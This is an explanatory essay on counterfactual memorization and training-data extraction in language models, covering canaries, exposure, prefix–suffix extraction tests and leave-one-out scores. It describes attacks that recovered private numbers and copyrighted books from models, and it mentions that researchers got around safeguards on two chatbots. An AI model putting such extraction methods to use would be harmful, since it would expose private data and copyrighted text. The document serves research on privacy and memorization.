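# Counterfactual memorization: when a training text can be said to have caused what a language model learned

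## What it means for training data to cause what a model does

Counterfactual memorization measures how much a language model's ability to predict a text depends on that text having been in its training data. Researchers compare models trained with the text to models trained without it, and count the text as memorized if the models trained with it predict it much better. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted the measure from a definition that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for classifiers. They wanted to separate memorization of rare, possibly private details from memorization of stock phrases and public knowledge, because earlier methods mostly found strings that recur often in the data. Calling a text memorized in this sense is a causal claim that its presence in the training data made the model better at predicting it. Such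 claims matter in disputes over copyright and personal data.

A language model might be able to complete a phone number that appears on only one web page, and also the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which thousands of documents state in one wording or another. It learned both from training data. The phone number obviously came from that one page, but for Paris it isn't even clear what would count as an answer to "which document did it?"

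### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model puts most of its probability on "France". The *loss* is the penalty for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next. It is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls toward 0.

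*Per-token accuracy* is a coarser score. It is the fraction of positions in a text where the model's most probable next token is the correct one. The model always gets the true preceding tokens, so a mistake doesn't affect later predictions, as it could if the model were writing freely. Zhang and colleagues use this score throughout. Their models for C4, a collection of web text, averaged only about 44% on the documents they had trained on and 28% on documents they had not.

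Training starts from random *parameters*, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. The training program shuffles the texts, cuts them into batches, and for each batch adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss: new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss on the batch. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied Pythia, a family of openly available models trained in 143,000 such steps, each on 1,024 sequences of about two thousand tokens. In a single pass through the data, the page with the phone number is used in only one step, alongside about a thousand unrelated sequences. Even so, language models sometimes reproduce whole training sequences word for word.

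The starting parameters and the order of the data both depend on a *random seed*, a number that fixes all the random draws in a run. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models. The differences between these models are called *training noise*, and they strongly affect what we can say about causes.

### Causes as things that make a difference

Hume stated a version of the idea behind the with-and-without comparison in 1748, and David Lewis developed it into a theory in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis took a cause to be "something that makes a difference". On his theory, if *c* and *e* are distinct events that both happened, *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have happened without *c*. To judge what would have happened, one imagines a world without *c* that is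 otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. Its past is the same until just before *c*, and events then follow the laws of nature.

That version assumes that the effect would definitely not have happened without the cause. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter registers enough clicks within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that makes the explosion far more likely. If the bomb then explodes, turning the dial was a cause, even though the bomb might have exploded anyway. To cover such cases, Lewis loosened the condition so that *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower than it actually was.

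The looser condition suits language models better, since their outputs are probabilities and their training involves random draws. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Lewis had in mind objective chances in the world, whereas the randomness in a training run comes from a seed that someone could have fixed in advance. But counterfactual memorization is recognizably a measure of the same idea, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still defines it as the expected accuracy of models trained with the text minus that of models trained without it.

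### When a cause has a backup

The test "without *c*, no *e*" gives an incomplete answer in cases of *overdetermination*, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of two assassins who shoot a president at the same instant, with both bullets entering the heart together. Either shot alone would have been enough, so the president would still have died if one assassin had been absent. By the test, neither shot caused the death, even though the president died of being shot. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside because he thought they elicit no clear judgement and so can't be used to tell a good theory of causation from a bad one. Others call both shots causes.

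*Preemption* looks similar, but here people have a clear judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, assassins A and B both take aim at a dictator, A fires, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds back. People judge that A, not B, killed the dictator. But B would have fired if A hadn't, so the death doesn't depend on A's shot either. Lewis responded by looking for a chain of dependences. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight (by then B has stood down), and the bullet depends on A taking aim, but no such chain connects B to the death.

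The repair fails if nothing stops the backup until the effect has happened. For example, suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's rock is already in the air, so the shattering never depends on Suzy's rock. Later philosophers, including Christopher Hitchcock, write the dependences as equations and hold some surrounding facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. For cases where both rocks hit at once, Hitchcock allows a weaker test that holds fixed something false, such as that Billy never threw. Each throw then counts as a cause.

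Training data is full of both patterns. Many documents state the capital of France, and a model could learn the fact without any one of them. Because the model sees these documents in order, early ones can also preempt later ones. Once a model predicts "France" with near-certainty, the loss on that token is close to zero, so the token barely changes the parameters when the same sentence appears in further documents. If the early documents had been missing, the model would have learned the fact from the later ones. Actual training runs probably mix the two patterns, because models also forget. Lesci and colleagues found that by the end of the first pass through the data, training on many batches no longer had a statistically significant effect on how well the models predicted those batches, so a late copy of a fact may restore what the model had learned from an early copy. The *degree of responsibility*,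 a graded measure of causation, is one way to give each of many such copies a share of the credit.

### Running the history that did not happen

Nobody can check most counterfactuals. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Philosophers need a theory of possible worlds largely because they can't observe the alternatives.

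To test whether the page with the phone number caused a model to learn it, researchers can delete the page, train again, and see whether the new model completes the number. This *leave-one-out comparison* makes training an unusually good place to apply Lewis's idea, because the "most similar possible world" can be specified as a training run with the same code, the same seed, and the same data minus one page.

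Retraining a model without one page, while keeping everything else the same, requires deciding what "the same" means. If deleting the page moves every later text up by one place, the later batches all change, and the two runs differ by more than the page. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids this by multiplying each training example's loss by a weight. Setting one weight to zero removes that example's contribution and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged.

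Retraining a large model once per document would take too much compute to be practical, so the field of *training data attribution* exists largely to estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining. Checking those estimates causally still requires retraining, on many different subsets of the data and with several seeds for each. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, found ways to do this with two to five times fewer retrainings, but the checks still take too much compute for anything but small models. Someone could retrain one of the largest models without a given text to see what changes, but almost certainly no one will.

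### One model, or a way of making models

"The page caused the model to learn the number" could be a claim about one particular model. It could also be a claim about a training procedure, that models trained this way tend to learn the number if the page is in the data and tend not to otherwise. Philosophers make the same distinction between "this patient's smoking caused this cancer" and "smoking causes cancer".

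Ilyas and Engstrom show where the two come apart. Let *f* be the output of a model trained on some chosen dataset, which varies with the seed, and let *p* be a prediction of that output made from the dataset alone. Writing E for the average over seeds, the expected squared error of the prediction is

E[(*p* − *f*)²] = (*p* − E[*f*])² + E[(*f* − E[*f*])²].

A better prediction can shrink the first term on the right. The other term is training noise, which no prediction from the data can reduce because the data didn't produce it. So when the seed varies, a method can at best predict what the training procedure does on average. If the experimenter fixes the starting parameters and the data order, the noise term drops to zero, and every remaining difference in output comes from the data. Under those conditions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B,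 a small language model, and predicted its test losses. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the losses from actual retraining. A method can therefore predict precisely how removing data changes a single model, at least for removals of that size from fine-tuning data.

However, a precise answer of this sort applies to only one seed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that training on the same data with a new seed can lead to widely different results. *f-INE* (2025) warns that someone who deletes data because it had little influence in one run may see an unexpected drop in performance in the next. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how removing a text changes the whole distribution. An average can hide such a change. In a toy curve-fitting task,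 removing one data point moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply increased the disagreement between runs.

Vary and colleagues measured the size of this noise by dividing the variance in a model's outputs due to seeds by the variance due to which random subset of the data it had trained on. The ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier, meaning that seeds caused more than three times as much variance as the choice of data. It was lower for two older language models, at 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering dataset and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. But these figures compare noise with the effect of changing a whole subset of the data. A single document would normally have a much smaller effect, which would be harder to distinguish from noise. The effect on the phone number might be detectable only because the test measures the model's prediction of the removed text itself.

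Whether a causal claim should be about one model or about the training procedure depends on why someone is asking. Someone whose phone number comes out of a commercial chatbot cares about that chatbot, while a developer deciding what to filter from the next dataset cares about the procedure. Most retraining experiments average over many runs, so they measure memorization for a type of model and not for a specific one, as Lesci and colleagues point out. The results of these experiments bear on the chatbot roughly as smoking statistics bear on one patient's cancer.

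### Three senses of "well defined"

Whether the question "which text caused this?" is well defined depends on what we require of an answer, and there are at least three requirements to distinguish.

- The question has a *definite answer* if there is a fact about what the model would have done without the text, once someone has specified which copies go, how to treat the seed and how to score the result.
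- The answer is *measurable* if someone can find that fact out, with the computing power they have and in spite of training noise. (Statisticians likewise distinguish the quantity they want, the estimand, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it.)
- The answer *names individual documents* if it comes down to this page or that one, as opposed to some large body of text.

The phone number is a clear case of a training text causing what a model does. If its ten digits were effectively random, a model that had never seen them would have about a one in ten billion chance of guessing them all. So if the model completes the number and only one page contains it, the model almost certainly would not have produced it without that page. The difference is large enough to show up in a few training runs with the page and a few without it, and a single document is responsible. A second copy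 elsewhere on the web would be enough to undermine this, because the model could then learn the number from either copy.

It is harder to say what taught a model that Paris is the capital of France. Thousands of pages state this fact, and the model would still learn it without any one of them, so each page makes practically no difference. Zhang and colleagues designed their measure so that removing one instance of a common text has only a minor effect. An effect that small is lost in training noise, so an experiment could show at most that it lies below some bound. If each page were tested this way, none would appear to matter, which, taken at face value, would mean that nothing in the training data taught the model the fact.

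Removing all of the pages together ought to remove the knowledge, but someone has to decide which pages those are. They surely include the ones with the exact sentence, and perhaps also pages that mention the French president flying home to Paris, or that contain a school quiz with the answer at the bottom. Until someone decides, the question about Paris doesn't have a definite answer either.

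## The view that verbatim reproduction identifies the source

The most direct way to show that a model learned from a text is to get the model to reproduce it. A long, unpredictable text is almost impossible to produce by chance, so a model that reproduces one must have learned it from a copy. This argument needs only the finished model and its output, with no retraining, and the conclusion applies to the specific chatbot in dispute. The argument also matters in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI, and expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

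### How unlikely a lucky guess is

A model that never trained on a random nine-digit number can only guess it, with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. The number contains log₂(10⁹) ≈ 29.9 bits of information, so guessing it is about as hard as correctly calling thirty coin flips in a row.

Prose is more predictable. The probability that a model writes a particular 50-token passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each correct token in turn. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if each of those were 90%, the passage would have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. At 50% per token, the probability would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. So the strength of the argument depends on how well a model would predict the passage if it had never trained on it.

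*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this using four books that Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, had trained on. The researchers paired each book with a newer one by the same author, then searched the newer book for the 50-token passage that the model was most likely to write. After they removed quotations from older sources, the highest probability in each newer book was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which is a geometric mean of 29% to 38% per token. Passages with a higher probability than any in the paired newer book covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*, which the model had also trained on.

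These figures also answer the objection that a language model will eventually produce any text by chance. Even if it would, the relevant measure is how many attempts it needs compared with similar text it was not trained on.

Short matches are much weaker evidence. The same researchers gave another open model, OLMo 2 32B, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written too late to be included. It completed the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the later ones. At fifty tokens, the rate for the training passages was 0.74%, and only one later passage matched, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

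For this reason, the usual minimum for a match is fifty tokens, or about 37 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported recovering most of some books from fine-tuned commercial models, but it counted matches as short as five words. Cooper (2026) objects to this in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. "Paris is the capital of France" is far too short to pass, and so predictable that a model would probably write it even if that exact wording had never appeared in its data.

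### Canaries

Comparing old books with new ones works only as well as the books match. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, avoided this difficulty by making up the text themselves. They called it a *canary*, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. In one of their experiments, they did the following:

1. They chose a sentence with a blank in it, "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
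2. They filled the blank at random and got 281265017.
3. They added the sentence to about five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result.
4. They computed how probable the model found the sentence with each of the billion possible numbers in the blank, and sorted the numbers from most to least probable.

The canary's place in this list is its *rank*. If R is the set of possible fillings and |R| is how many there are, then

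exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

The canary ranked first out of a billion, so its exposure was 29.9 − 0 = 29.9, the highest possible. A rank of 1,000 would have given 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, a rank halfway down the list 1, and last place 0. The model assigned the second-ranked number, 281265117, about one-fifteenth of the canary's probability, though the two differ by only one digit.

Even so, the model would not necessarily have generated the number. After "The random number is", its most probable next digit was 0, but the canary starts with 2. Exposure can therefore detect learning that the model's output would not reveal, and *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses the same formula to detect such weak traces.

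The random draw makes this a controlled experiment. If the researchers had chosen 123456789, a high rank would have meant little, because people often write that string and a model might favor it anyway. The other 999,999,999 numbers serve as controls because each was equally likely to be drawn. If training on the canary had no effect, its rank would be equally likely to be anything from one to a billion, so its chance of landing in the top *k* would be *k* in a billion. The experiment needs only one training run, because it compares strings rather than models trained with and without the canary.

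Real texts don't allow such a clean comparison, because publishing a text can change the rest of the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) describes a hypothetical in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him. A meaningless string hidden in a web page almost certainly wouldn't change other pages in this way.

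Carlini and colleagues also tracked when the effect arose. They turned off shuffling so that the canary appeared at the same point in every pass through the data, and estimated its exposure after each batch. Exposure jumped after the batch containing the canary, then fluctuated and tended to fall until the canary appeared again. In another test, they limited how much any single example could change the parameters and added random noise to the updates. Estimated exposure dropped from 31 to about 3 or less. (The estimates come from a fitted curve, so they can exceed the true maximum.) Both results are expected if the canary itself was responsible.

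The number of copies a model needs to memorize a canary varies enormously. The small news model needed only one, repeated on every pass through the training data. An English–Vietnamese translation model needed four. Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in emails, trained on billions of word sequences, and even 10,000 copies of a canary raised the canary's exposure only to about 10. At that exposure, the canary ranks in roughly the top thousandth of possible phrases, and the researchers' search algorithm could not recover it.

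To check that planting the secrets hadn't created the effect, they also trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The emails contained ten credit card and Social Security numbers that staff had sent one another, and the algorithm recovered three of them.

### What counts as extractable

Real texts such as novels and news articles are not drawn at random, so researchers usually test whether the model reproduces them verbatim. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) gave an early definition, under which a string is extractable if it is the model's most probable continuation of some prompt. Taken literally, this definition makes every string extractable, since a capable model will repeat any sentence on request. They excluded such cases by using only short prompts. The comparison with unseen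 text also excludes them, because a model repeats new sentences just as well as ones it was trained on.

The standard test today splits 100 tokens of training data into a *prefix*, the first fifty tokens, and a *suffix*, the last fifty. The researcher prompts the model with the prefix and generates a continuation by *greedy decoding*, taking the most probable token at every step. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extractable. Extractable memorization is roughly the ability to reproduce a training text word for word when prompted.

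Greedy decoding can miss a lot of memorized text. Suppose a model assigns a probability of nearly 100% to each of 49 tokens in a 50-token suffix, but assigns 40% to the remaining token and 60% to another token in its place. Greedy decoding will choose the wrong token every time, so the passage fails the test. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a model doing that would write the whole suffix on about 40% of attempts.

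*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with one that allows for repeated attempts. Let *q* be the probability that the model writes the exact suffix in a single attempt. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the passage counts as extractable if this chance reaches a chosen level *p*. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges the condition to give the number of attempts:

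n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If *q* is 1%, for example, it takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. Researchers with access to the token probabilities can compute *q* without sampling, by multiplying those probabilities together after one pass through the text.

The formula also shows that a text can leave a clear trace in a model even when no one could ever get the model to reproduce it. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues now want to reserve "extractable" for text that exceeds the unseen-text baseline and can be generated within a realistic number of attempts. With a budget of 100,000 attempts, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5% to 12.3%, or to 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

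This gap matters for the causal argument, which depends on the model giving the text a probability too high to explain without training on it, whether or not a user could ever see the output. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes a similar distinction for lawyers. It describes memorization as something that happens when a model is trained, and regurgitation as only a symptom of it.

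### From GPT-2 to whole books

Before 2020, many people assumed that large models didn't memorize much, since they did almost as well on new text as on their training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a model can do almost as well on new text on average and still memorize some of its training data. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, for instance because GPT-2 assigned them a much higher probability than another model did. OpenAI helped them check the samples against the training data, and over 600 were word-for-word copies. Some contained names, phone numbers or long random identifiers that appeared in only one document.

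Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data when the model is larger, the text appears more often in the data, or the prompt is longer. All three relationships were log-linear, so each doubling of model size, repetitions or prompt length adds a roughly constant amount to the fraction reproduced.

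Recent studies have recovered far longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time and computed the probability that a model would generate the second half of the window when given the first half. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%.

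Most models had memorized very little of most books. For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages passed, but the share varied widely between books. Passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time covered 43% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and the chapter headings, Llama generated nearly the whole Harry Potter book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

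They ran the same procedure on books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of the novels, no other passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ percent.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test, because their developers train them to refuse such requests and usually don't reveal the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, nevertheless recovered long stretches of text from four chatbots that were on the market in 2025. They tried thirteen books, supplied only a short opening from each, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For two of the models they first had to get around safeguards. These were their results for the first Harry Potter novel:

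| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect the refusal more than what it had memorized. Most other combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less.

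As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the four models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training cutoffs, and none could continue its opening. But none could continue *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 romance that has been in Books3 for years. A failed attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model never trained on a book, though reproducing thousands of words in the right order is much better evidence that it did, because chance can't plausibly account for that.

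### Some copy, but which one?

A successful extraction establishes that the training data contained at least one copy of the passage, or something very close to it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if any sequence in the data matches it to within a chosen tolerance, because a model trained on a near-duplicate has, for practical purposes, been trained on the passage. They give the same argument in reply to experiments in which models completed texts that researchers thought they had removed from training.

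Sometimes a search of the data can finish the job. If a random identifier appears in only one of GPT-2's training documents, then that document is the source, just as the single page was for the phone number. (The identifier may still appear many times within that document, so even here the source isn't necessarily a single sentence.)

The source of a memorized book passage is often unclear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Four short stretches passed the test. They included verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Coates quotes and which appear widely on the web. Llama, which had trained on Coates's book, also gave these stretches a high probability, but it may have learned them partly or wholly from other sources. The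 seven largest models in the study all memorized the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain lines that people often quote online.

Even a search for the source can return too many candidates. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) searched a collection of large public datasets for text that models had memorized. One of these datasets, RedPajama, held the second-largest number of memorized passages but the fewest that were unique to it, because the other datasets contained most of the same text.

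Duplication makes the problem worse, because the more copies of a text the training data contains, the more likely the model is to reproduce it and the harder it is to tell which copy was responsible.

Whether this matters depends on what someone means by "source". A novelist may only need to show that the model learned from the novel, no matter which copy. But an engineer who wants to make the model forget the novel has to know which files to delete. Llama's recitation of Harry Potter doesn't show whether the model needed the Books3 copy or could have done nearly as well with the other copies and quotations in its training data.

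## The view that a cause is a gap between models trained with and without a text

To find out whether a model needed a particular copy of a text, researchers have to look at models that never trained on that copy. Extraction tests skip this step and, as Lesci and colleagues point out, implicitly assume that a model trained without the text would have had no chance of generating it. Counterfactual memorization instead measures the gap between models trained with and without the text.

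### Why a good classifier may have to memorize

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined this gap for classifiers, which are models that assign a label such as "bird" or "bus" to an image. Let S be a dataset, A a training algorithm, and h the classifier that A produces. For an image xᵢ in S with label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i].

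The probabilities are over the random seed. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a blurry photo of a bird in 95% of runs that include the photo and 20% of runs that don't. The photo's score is then 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized if its score is above a fixed level, such as 0.5.

He was trying to explain why classifiers memorize at all. Image classifiers typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even when they get only 50–80% of new images right. The same algorithms can fit more than 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with entirely random labels. The most accurate classifiers fit mislabeled photos, although according to the standard theory a training algorithm should avoid this because it doesn't help with new photos.

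Feldman's explanation is that the data has a *long tail*. Pictures of birds fall into many groups, by species, angle, lighting and so on. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a training set of *n* pictures will contain many groups exactly once. Suppose it has a single photo of a heron flying at dusk. If such pictures make up about one in *n* of all pictures, the classifier will probably be given more of them, and memorizing the label will help it classify them. If the photo is a one-off, memorizing its label is useless. A single example doesn't show which is the case, so an algorithm can benefit from the useful examples only by memorizing the useless ones too.

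The benefit can be large. Feldman worked out a case with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 groups, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples would each be the only one from their group. With ten classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and an algorithm that didn't fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

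The average memorization score over all examples equals the *generalization gap*, which practitioners already track and which is training accuracy minus accuracy on new data. This is because average accuracy on images that were in the training set is training accuracy, and average accuracy on images left out of it is accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images and 75% of new images right therefore has an average score of about 0.25.

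### From millions of training runs to thousands

Applying the definition directly takes a leave-one-out comparison for every example. Estimating a probability with a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² training runs, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about a hundred runs without each example. For 50,000 examples, that is about five million runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this with *subset sampling*. They trained each classifier on a random 70% of the images, so it could serve as a model trained with any image in that 70% and without any image in the other 30%. They could then estimate scores for every image in a collection from one set of classifiers, using 2,000 for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections.

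About 32% of the ImageNet images scored 0.3 or higher. Images with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those with scores near one were atypical, ambiguous or mislabeled. Removing the high-scoring 32% lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorized images therefore contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though some were mislabeled.

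The pairs of training and test images that Feldman and Zhang found are more convincing evidence for the theory. They searched for memorized training images that raised a model's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 0.15. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 had only one such training image. In CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, they then removed all the training images in such pairs and retrained. Accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%.

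When the effect was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photos. But more than 80% of the effects were smaller than that, and most of those pairs were different photos of similar-looking things. So for images, one training example can be identified as the cause of a correct answer about something else.

### The formula for language models

A document has no single label for a model to get right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of a correct label with per-token accuracy:

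mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), given x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x), given x ∉ S].

Here x is a document in the dataset D, and S is a random subset of D. A(S) is the model that the training algorithm produces from S, and M(A(S), x) is that model's per-token accuracy on x. E averages over the choice of subset and the random seed. The formula subtracts the average accuracy of the OUT models, whose subsets didn't include x, from that of the IN models, whose subsets did.

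To estimate it, Zhang and colleagues did the following:

1. They drew 400 random subsets of the corpus, each with a quarter of the documents.
2. They trained a new model on each subset.
3. They measured the per-token accuracy of all 400 models on a document x.
4. They sorted the models into IN and OUT models for x.
5. They subtracted the average accuracy of the OUT models from that of the IN models.

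Steps 3 to 5 need no further training, so the same 400 models give a score for every document in the corpus.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Since each subset is a random quarter, a given document will have about 100 IN models and 300 OUT models. Suppose the IN models average 0.80 on the document and the OUT models 0.30, so its score is 0.50. If accuracy within each group varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the score is

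√(0.10²/100 + 0.10²/300) ≈ 0.012.

A standard error of 0.012 is more than precise enough for a gap of 0.50, but far too coarse for a document whose true effect was 0.001. Reducing the standard error to half that effect would take more than 200,000 models. Luck also matters more when there are many documents. If none of two million documents had any effect, the highest estimated score would still probably be about 0.06.

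This procedure has the same logic as a drug trial. The training runs are the patients, the treatment is including x in the data, and the outcome is the model's accuracy on x. Every run has two potential outcomes, one with x and one without, but researchers see only one of them. Because chance decides which runs get x, the IN and OUT models don't differ systematically in any other way, including their other documents, starting parameters and data order. The gap between the two averages is therefore an unbiased estimate of the *average treatment effect*, which is the difference between the two potential outcomes averaged over all runs. Random assignment plays the same role for ordinary documents as the randomly drawn digits did for canaries, and the same 400 runs provide estimates for millions of documents.

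However, this average is over different training data as well as different seeds. A random quarter of the corpus contains fewer other documents that could have taught the model the same thing as x, so x will often look more important than it would in a leave-one-out comparison on the whole corpus. Feldman and Zhang used 70% of their images partly to stay closer to the full dataset.

### What the models memorized

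Zhang and colleagues used English news articles from RealNews, web pages from C4, and Wikipedia articles from Wiki40B. They took the first 2²¹ documents (about 2.1 million) from each collection and trained 400 models per collection, each with about 112 million parameters. Each model made 60 passes through a quarter of the selected documents from its collection. They chose 60 passes so that the models would fit the data well enough to show memorization. Accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five passes, so the models were heavily overfitted by the end.

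Text in an unusual format scored highest. In RealNews, a report on job discrimination in all capitals scored 0.65, and a notice partly in Arabic and a recipe for pork soup with noodles each scored about 0.58. Many reports of specific events scored lower, such as an article about a suspended Texas student, at 0.28. Documents made from templates scored lowest. Two notices about newly available stock options, which differed in little except the company and the figures, both scored about 0.036. Other low scorers included C4 pages reserved for school alumni who had not yet registered and Wikipedia stubs about unincorporated communities in Virginia.

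Whole websites differed in the same way. The United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, scored high, while Hot Air, a commentary site that often quotes other news outlets, scored low.

The score measures how much training on a document improves a model's predictions of that document. The improvement can come from the document's formatting as much as from its facts, so a high score doesn't mean that the document contains private or otherwise interesting information. Text in capitals, for example, is hard to predict because its tokens are uncommon, regardless of its content.

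It is also unclear how high a score has to be to count as memorization. If Feldman's connection to the generalization gap holds here, the average score should be roughly the models' accuracy on training documents minus their accuracy on new ones. For RealNews that is 47.6% − 31.1%, or about 0.165, and the other two collections give nearly the same figure. The observed scores fit this well. During training, only 0.5% of documents never rose above 0.1, while 85% never rose above 0.2. After 60 passes, nearly every document had some effect on the models, and the high-scoring documents stand out against that background.

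Memorization was highest for documents of intermediate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues measured how easy each document was by adding its IN and OUT accuracies together. The easiest documents had low memorization scores because the OUT models already predicted them well. The hardest also had low scores because even the IN models couldn't learn them, and many of these documents were badly formatted or in a foreign language.

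This pattern is partly arithmetic. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so if the IN and OUT accuracies add up to 0.4 or 1.6, they can't differ by more than 0.4. But the pattern means a low score has two possible explanations. Either the model can predict the document well without training on it, or it can't learn the document even when trained on it. Telling these apart requires the separate IN and OUT accuracies.

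Zhang and colleagues found that about 38,000 of the RealNews documents had at least one near-duplicate in the collection. Among these, the correlation between a document's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Counterfactual memorization falls with repetition because the OUT models can still learn from the remaining copies. Extraction rates rise with the number of copies, so the two measures differ most for the most repeated texts.

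To check that 400 models were enough, the researchers ranked the documents using separate sets of models and compared the rankings. The rankings already agreed closely with 96 models in each set. They note that training noise would have made a single pair of models that differed in only one document useless for this.

### The effect of one text on another

The same models can also show whether training on one document helps with a different one. For a training document x and another text x′, Zhang and colleagues define *counterfactual influence* as

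infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′), given x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x′), given x ∉ S].

The models are still sorted by whether they trained on x, but they are now tested on how well they predict x′. If x′ is x, the formula gives counterfactual memorization.

They computed the influence of every training document on articles held out for validation. For most held-out articles, every single training document had an influence close to zero. The exceptions included these pairs from RealNews:

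| Training article and held-out article | Memorization of the training article | Influence on the held-out article |
|---|---|---|
| The same Reuters report from an archaeological dig, at two web addresses | 0.378 | 0.378 |
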